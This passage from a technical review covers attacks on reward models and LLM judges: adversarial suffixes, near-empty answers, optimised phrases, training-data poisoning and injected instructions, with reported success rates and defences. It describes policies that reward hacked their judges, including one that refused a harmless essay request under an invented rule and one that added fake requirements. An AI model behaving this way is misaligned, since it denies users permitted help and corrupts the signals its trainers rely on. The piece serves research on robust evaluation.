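If ten tokens each moved the Llama-based model's score by a typical 0.24 points in the same direction, the total change would be 2.4 points, less than one typical token causes in the standard version. But these figures are averages over ordinary responses, so they don't limit what an unusual suffix can do. The design of the loss also gives little protection. The new terms use the final score as a fixed target, so if a misleading ending raises that score, they train the earlier scores to predict the higher value.

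### The Rome examples

Nikulkov illustrates the method with answers to the question "What is the capital of Italy?", scored by the model built on Qwen3 32B. The answer "Rome" gets the highest final score. In "Rome, also known as The Eternal City", the score falls as the extra phrase begins and only partly recovers once the phrase proves true. False or misleading additions also lower the score, as in "Rome, GA", a town in the US state of Georgia, and "Rome, also known as The City of Love". When extra words come first, as in "It is Rome", the score starts low and climbs sharply at the name of the city.

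The initial fall makes sense for a forecast, because a comma after "Rome" means that more text is coming, and that text could be wrong. The partial recovery suggests that the model responds to the suffix's meaning as well as its presence, as a good reader would. No ending in the example scored higher than the bare answer.

This example covers only one question with five short answers. In the longer answers, the suffix makes up most of the response, so the example doesn't show how the model would treat a closing phrase after 400 tokens of text. Nikulkov also doesn't report a standard reward model's scores for the same answers. That model might have ranked "Rome" first too, in which case the coherent training would not explain the ranking.

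### Can cut-off text now get a usable score?

Coherent reward models that ranked whole responses well ranked half-responses almost as well. A coherent model trained on Skywork's preference pairs ranked half-responses from the same source correctly 84.6% of the time, compared with 92.1% for whole ones. The figures were 71.1% and 75.4% on UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, and 58.0% and 62.6% on Anthropic's comparisons.

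The exact scores are less reliable. Early in a response, the model's scores are too low for responses people chose and too high for those they rejected. Responses with high-scoring prefixes also tend to finish with even higher scores than predicted. Some error remains until the end because the score often jumps sharply at the EOS token. Nikulkov considers this jump reasonable, since the response could still add something right or wrong until that token appears.

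A more basic problem is that the score predicts the quality of the finished response. Suppose a policy hits the length limit partway through an answer whose likely completions average 2.0. The coherent model scores the fragment at about 2.0, although the reader never gets the rest. That is better than an arbitrary score, but it doesn't reward the policy for finishing, so training would still need a separate penalty for a missing EOS token. If the scorer's own length limit cuts off the ending, the score is based on ordinary continuations and doesn't account for a hostile ending.

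Nikulkov also used both kinds of reward model to train policies with reinforcement learning. An automatic judge rated the policies about equally, preferring the coherent model's policy in 33.7% of comparisons and the standard model's in 34.3%. This is no evidence that the coherent model's policy found fewer errors to exploit. The coherent model could also replace a second network that predicts rewards during training, which cut peak memory use by 27%.

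Nikulkov did not search for hostile suffixes against either version. Coherent scores might even let an attacker run such a search with less compute. Someone with access to the model could get a meaningful score for every shorter version of a suffix in one pass through the network, then keep the one that worked best.

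## Judges that write a verdict or a critique

A generative judge has no scoring head, but if it answers with a single word, it still computes that word from the hidden state at its last position. A language model gives each word in its vocabulary a logit by multiplying a learned vector for the word by the last hidden state. If the judge has to answer YES or NO, the log-odds of YES are

ln( P(YES) / P(NO) ) = (v_YES − v_NO) · h_T

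where v_YES and v_NO are the learned vectors of the two words. This has the same form as w · h_T, with the difference between the two vectors in place of the reward head's weights. Replacing a classifier reward model with a one-word judge therefore doesn't remove the single reading position.

### What stands between the response and the verdict

The text just before the reading position is different, though. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a prompt that puts the correct answer and the word "Output:" after the response. The response's writer can't choose the last token, so a suffix can act only through attention, as it does when a chat template ends in a fixed marker. Instructions after the response may also help the judge, because the model can use their positions to pick out the parts of the response that matter for the verdict.

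The new weakness is that the judge receives the response and the developer's instructions as one text. The judge is a language model that has learned to follow instructions, and a sentence in the response can look like an instruction.

Other judges give a grade. To get a finer score than a whole number, the software can weight each grade k by its probability:

score = Σ k × P(k)

If a judge gives grade 3 a probability of 0.5, grade 4 a probability of 0.3 and grade 5 a probability of 0.2, the score is the weighted average, 3.7. A suffix can't raise this score above the top grade, but that limit does little to protect a ranking, because a good response can't score higher than a bad one that has reached the top grade.

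A critique-based judge writes reasons c before the verdict v, so the chance of a verdict is an average over the critiques it might write:

P(v | x, y) = Σ_c P(c | x, y) × P(v | x, y, c)

Suppose a response contains no answer, and the judge has a 70% chance of noting this in its critique. If it does, it accepts the response only 2% of the time. Otherwise, it accepts the response 95% of the time. Overall, it accepts the response about 30% of the time (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.95). A critique can therefore protect the verdict by placing the judge's note about the missing answer right before it. But anything in the response that changes the critique can also change the verdict, for example by supplying reasons that the judge repeats.

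A judge's written reasons can affect its verdict only if they come before it. Omni-Judge, a judge for mathematics, copies out the student's final answer, gives its verdict and then justifies it, so causal attention prevents the justification from affecting the verdict. Some models write a critique and then output a number. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) treats this hybrid as a special type of generative reward model.

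### Near-empty answers accepted as correct

Zhao and colleagues discovered a weakness in one-word judges when a training run failed. They were training a policy, Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 questions with known answers. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with the correct answer and output YES, for a reward of 1, or NO, for a reward of 0. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its responses consisted only of "Thought Process:", and another 3% only of "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of these responses. A small penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent the collapse.

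They then submitted ten near-empty texts as complete responses: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, two phrases that introduce reasoning, and the word "Solution" in four languages. The questions came from two general test sets and three mathematical ones, which ranged from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to the AIME competition. None of the texts contains an answer, so every YES is an error. The table gives each judge's average error rate across all texts and test sets, its highest single rate, and its agreement with people on 500 ordinary responses (1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

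| Judge | Average error rate | Highest | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 0.81 |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
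| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM 32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

The last five judges had special training for checking answers. The general-purpose models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

Qwen2.5 72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did on ordinary responses, yet it accepted two-thirds of the near-empty ones. Some errors depended on the exact character in the response. On MATH, a set of secondary-school problems, General-Verifier accepted a blank space 66.8% of the time but a full stop only 1.3% of the time.

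Larger judges were not reliably safer. Among Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the smallest made the fewest errors, but its verdicts barely agreed with people's (0.10). Errors rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The two Llama models differed far less, so the pattern may be specific to Qwen.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the correct answer with their own solution instead of with the response. To test this, they removed the question from the prompt. The error rate of Qwen2.5 72B fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. The mathematical results fit the hypothesis well but don't prove it, because removing the question also shortens and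 simplifies the prompt.

A near-empty response leaves the judge with a question, a correct answer and almost nothing to compare with that answer. This is true wherever the judge computes its verdict, so the weakness has little to do with the end of a response.

### Does written reasoning help?

Zhao and colleagues also had four judges reason step by step before giving a verdict, sampled five outputs each time and took the majority verdict. The table compares the resulting error rates with those of direct one-word verdicts.

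| Judge | All sets: direct | All sets: reasoning | GSM8K: direct | GSM8K: reasoning | AIME: direct | AIME: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 40.4% | 12.8% | 87.6% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 50.9% | 87.6% | 95.5% | 54.0% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 41.5% | 79.1% | 77.9% | 82.0% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 69.4% | 83.4% | 96.7% | 89.1% | 57.4% |

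They conclude that reasoning and voting do not reliably improve robustness. That is fair but understates the results, since the average error rate fell for three of the four judges. The pattern across test sets also fits their hypothesis. A judge that reasons about an easy arithmetic problem will usually reach the correct answer, match it to the reference answer and accept the empty response. On AIME problems, the judge's own solution fails more often.

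Part of each change in the table could come from voting alone. If a judge wrongly accepts a response in 60% of independent samples, a majority vote over five samples accepts it 68% of the time, while a 40% rate falls to 32%.

### Judges retrained to reject empty answers

The two Master-RMs in the first table are Zhao and colleagues' remedy. They started with 160,000 published examples, each with a question, a correct answer, a response and a verdict from Qwen2.5 72B. They then took 20,000 step-by-step responses written by GPT-4o-mini, cut each to its first sentence, which usually just restates the task, and added these to the set with the label NO. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on the combined set, which contained none of the ten test texts.

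The smaller model's average error rate fell from 12.6% to 0.1%, but most of the drop did not depend on the new examples. Multi-sub RM, which has the same base model and learned only from the original 160,000 examples, already had a rate of 1.1%. The new examples helped more with its remaining weak spots, lowering the highest rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. They did little harm to ordinary judging. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.5% on VerifyBench, a benchmark for checking answers against known ones, and rose from 82.5% to 84.4% on its harder version.

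A list of forbidden phrases would have been a poor defense. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for ones similar to their test phrases. GPT-4o accepted one of the matches, "Let's do this step by step.", as a correct answer to half of the GSM8K questions.

All the added examples are openings. Zhao and colleagues note that similar cues, such as remarks about having checked the work, can appear near the end of a response, but they leave these to later research. It is therefore unknown how well the retrained judges resist a misleading ending.

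### Phrases added to the end

Research on endings began with judges that are now very old. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for short phrases that would raise the score of any text. They tried each word from an English word list, kept the one that raised the average score most, and repeated this to build phrases of up to four words. The search needed only 40 summaries or 24 dialogue replies. They then tested the phrases on new texts, using FlanT5-XL (3 billion parameters) either to grade one text at a time or to choose the better of two.

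| Text and quality judged | Grade out of 5: before → after | Chance of winning a comparison: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall | 3.73 → 4.74 | 50.0% → 51.3% |
| Summaries, consistency | 3.88 → 4.35 | 50.0% → 57.1% |
| Replies, overall | 2.93 → 4.63 | 50.0% → 53.9% |
| Replies, continuity | 3.02 → 4.32 | 50.0% → 54.1% |

Adding four words to almost any text was enough to rank it first when the judge gave grades, but changed the results of pairwise comparisons only slightly. Raina and colleagues explain that in a comparison the phrase has to work against every possible competing text. They also searched for phrases that worked whether the altered text was shown first or second, which is harder.

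FlanT5's encoder reads the whole text in both directions and its decoder produces the grade, so the phrases must exploit something other than last-token pooling. Some of them also worked on causal models (Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5), especially for the continuity of replies, though the results for summaries were mixed. Nobody tested the phrases at the start of the text, so their position may not have mattered.

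As a defence, Raina and colleagues flagged texts to which a language model assigned low probability. The best F1 scores ranged from about 0.70 to 0.82. They call this fairly effective, though flagging every text would have scored 0.67 because half of the test texts contained an attack.

Later results weaken their advice to prefer pairwise comparison. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, describes JudgeDeceiver, an attack that optimises text to make a judge choose one response from several. Its average success rates against four open models were 89 to 99%. Text optimised on Llama 3 8B also worked 79% of the time against GPT-4. Pairwise comparison may still make a simple word search harder, but it doesn't stop a stronger attack.

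Measuring attacks on grades also requires a baseline. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, a 2025 study of adversarial tokens, a 70-billion-parameter judge gave a grade of 4 or 5 to 80.9% of rejected responses after manipulation and to 37.7% without it, so the attack accounts for only a little over half of the 80.9%. The baseline percentages match a sample of 53 responses rather than the stated 100, and the two rates may not come from the same responses.

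### Other attacks and defences

Attacks can also target a judge before anyone uses it. In one study that Al Masoud and colleagues review, corrupting 1% of a judge's training data tripled the attacker's score. In another, subtle changes to the written grading criteria lowered a judge's accuracy on harmlessness by up to 27.9% while its benchmark results stayed good. A classifier reward model has no written criteria to corrupt, but an attacker can still corrupt its training data.

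Attackers can target a judge in use by inserting instructions into a response, imitating reasoning, or breaking up words so that the tokenizer splits them in unfamiliar ways. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 attacks and found fake reasoning among the most consistently successful. Its test of Alibaba's commercial judging platform is the case closest to the question of how endings affect scores. The platform resisted ordinary attacks, but Al Masoud and colleagues report that optimised text followed by a long irrelevant suffix raised the average score it gave from about 1.5 to more than 6. They don't separate the effect of the suffix from the effect of its length.

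Changing only the wording of the judge's prompt changed robustness by up to 40 percentage points. Using a second language model to detect attacks was a defence that offered a good balance between protection and normal accuracy, but it required an extra call for each response. Another study in the review found that attacks succeeded 32 to 67% of the time against single defences and 10 to 19% of the time against committees of seven different models. A committee helps only to the extent that its members make different errors.

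### A suffix that a policy learned by itself

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges with and without written reasoning as sources of reward. Their reference judge, the large open model gpt-oss-120b, graded responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict those grades, some directly and others after first imitating the reference judge's reasoning. The researchers then trained policies on the smaller judges' grades and had the reference judge assess the results.

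With direct judges, every policy ended up severely reward hacking. The training judge's grades rose, mostly to the maximum of 9, while the reference judge's grades fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed the hacking. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference judge's grades rose as well, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly.

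The responses themselves weaken this evidence for written reasoning. A policy based on Llama 3.1 8B had learned to refuse the request and write a marker suggesting that its response was over. It then praised the refusal and quoted an invented rule against the request. In one example, the user had only asked for an essay on habits that lead to success. The researchers read more than 100 outputs, and all of them followed this strategy. Much of the manipulation comes after the apparent end of the response, so the policy had discovered a suffix attack on judges that reason before they grade.

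The attack also worked on judges that were not used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares responses with those of a fixed model, the policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, above Gemini 2.5, but only 39.1% on difficult general prompts. Another policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the difficult prompts. It added made-up requirements that its own response met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

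When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without showing them the reference judge's reasoning, the policies trained with those judges failed in the same way as those trained with direct judges, so reasoning alone did not produce the high grades from the reference judge. Adding written criteria to a direct judge didn't help either. The judges that learned from the reference judge's reasoning may therefore have also inherited the reference judge's blind spots, which would explain how policies learned to fool both.

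Agreement with the reference judge on ordinary responses did not predict any of this. The 14-billion-parameter direct judge scored slightly higher on agreement than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect).

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

The case for critiques assumes that the verdict follows from them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) credits generative judges with greater robustness and accuracy than models that output only a score, but finds that their critiques are often poor when compared with human critiques of the same pairs of responses. A correct choice came with a flawed critique 26.1% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a judge with 7 billion parameters. In mathematics, correct answers rarely came with invalid reasoning. A judge choosing between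 two responses will be right half the time by guessing, whereas guessing the answer to a mathematical problem seldom works.

The exact rates are uncertain, because Gemini 2.5 Pro graded how well the critiques matched and the researchers checked this method on only 49 examples. "Flawed" also covers critiques that are true but miss the main problem. Even so, a fluent critique is weak evidence that the judge assessed the right things.

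Wang and colleagues therefore reward a judge for writing critiques that resemble human ones as well as for choosing correctly. Human critiques are expensive, so they train another model to predict this reward as a single number. Training a judge with this model reintroduces a numerical reward model, which now scores the judge, and the judge could learn to write critiques that the model overrates.

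### Classifiers and judges on the same responses

The most dramatic results for the two kinds of scorer are not comparable. In TOMPA, gibberish beat GPT-5's answers up to 100% of the time on a classifier reward model, while in tests by Zhao and colleagues, near-empty answers fooled Qwen2.5 72B 67% of the time. TOMPA trained its attack on tens of thousands of scored responses, whereas Zhao and colleagues used ten fixed texts. Their judges were also given the correct answer, which ordinary classifier reward models don't receive.

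Few studies have tested generative judges and classifiers on the same manipulated responses. The best direct result in favour of a generative judge comes from the code test in reWordBench, where Skywork's judge scored 62% and its classifier 15%, but the two models also differed in training.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) found the opposite for written reasoning. It used empty characters, garbled text and similar tricks to attack models that check mathematical answers. The models that wrote out their reasoning were easy to fool, while xVerify, which gives its judgment directly, was notably more robust. Training a policy with a direct verifier as the reward also produced no reward hacking. However, xVerify is not a classifier reward model with a scoring head, and it differs from the other models in training and size. Fine-tuning made some verifiers more accurate but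 easier to exploit, so training could explain much of the difference in robustness.

How a generative judge was trained matters in general. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes judges that are only prompted from judges trained to evaluate, and considers the prompted ones prone to stylistic shortcuts. The gap between Qwen2.5 7B (12.6%) and Multi-sub RM (1.1%) in Zhao and colleagues' tests shows how misleading it would be to compare a trained classifier with an untrained judge.

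*Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, by Zhou, Ji and colleagues, is a closer match, although it did not manipulate any responses. Using the same base models and preference data, it compared a scalar reward read at the EOS token with a reward from a model that rewrites the response. Under the second reward, tokens that match the rewrite get +1 until the first mismatch. After that, mismatches get −1 and matches get 0. The next table shows results for policies trained on each reward. The helpfulness scores come from a separate safety experiment, where a low score is a sign of needless refusals.

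| Base model | Reward | Average summary length | GPT-4 win rate against start | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | None (start) | 147.3 | 0.50 | −3.45 |
| Gemma 2B | Scalar at EOS | 162.2 | 0.61 | −9.57 |
| Gemma 2B | Rewriting, summed | 145.3 | 0.80 | −9.16 |
| Gemma 2B | Rewriting, per token | 149.2 | 0.83 | −4.14 |
| Llama 2 7B | None (start) | 146.7 | 0.50 | −2.65 |
| Llama 2 7B | Scalar at EOS | 164.1 | 0.54 | −12.23 |
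| Llama 2 7B | Rewriting, summed | 144.2 | 0.78 | −8.22 |
| Llama 2 7B | Rewriting, per token | 145.0 | 0.81 | −4.03 |

Both versions of the rewriting reward prevented the growth in length that the scalar reward caused. The chosen summaries in the training data were longer 61% of the time, and the scalar model evidently picked up this bias. Summing the token rewards into one number left the smaller policy almost as unhelpful as the scalar reward did, so most of the improvement in helpfulness came from giving the policy a separate reward for each token. A classifier reward model's score could also be assigned token by token, but Zhou and colleagues did not include that comparison.
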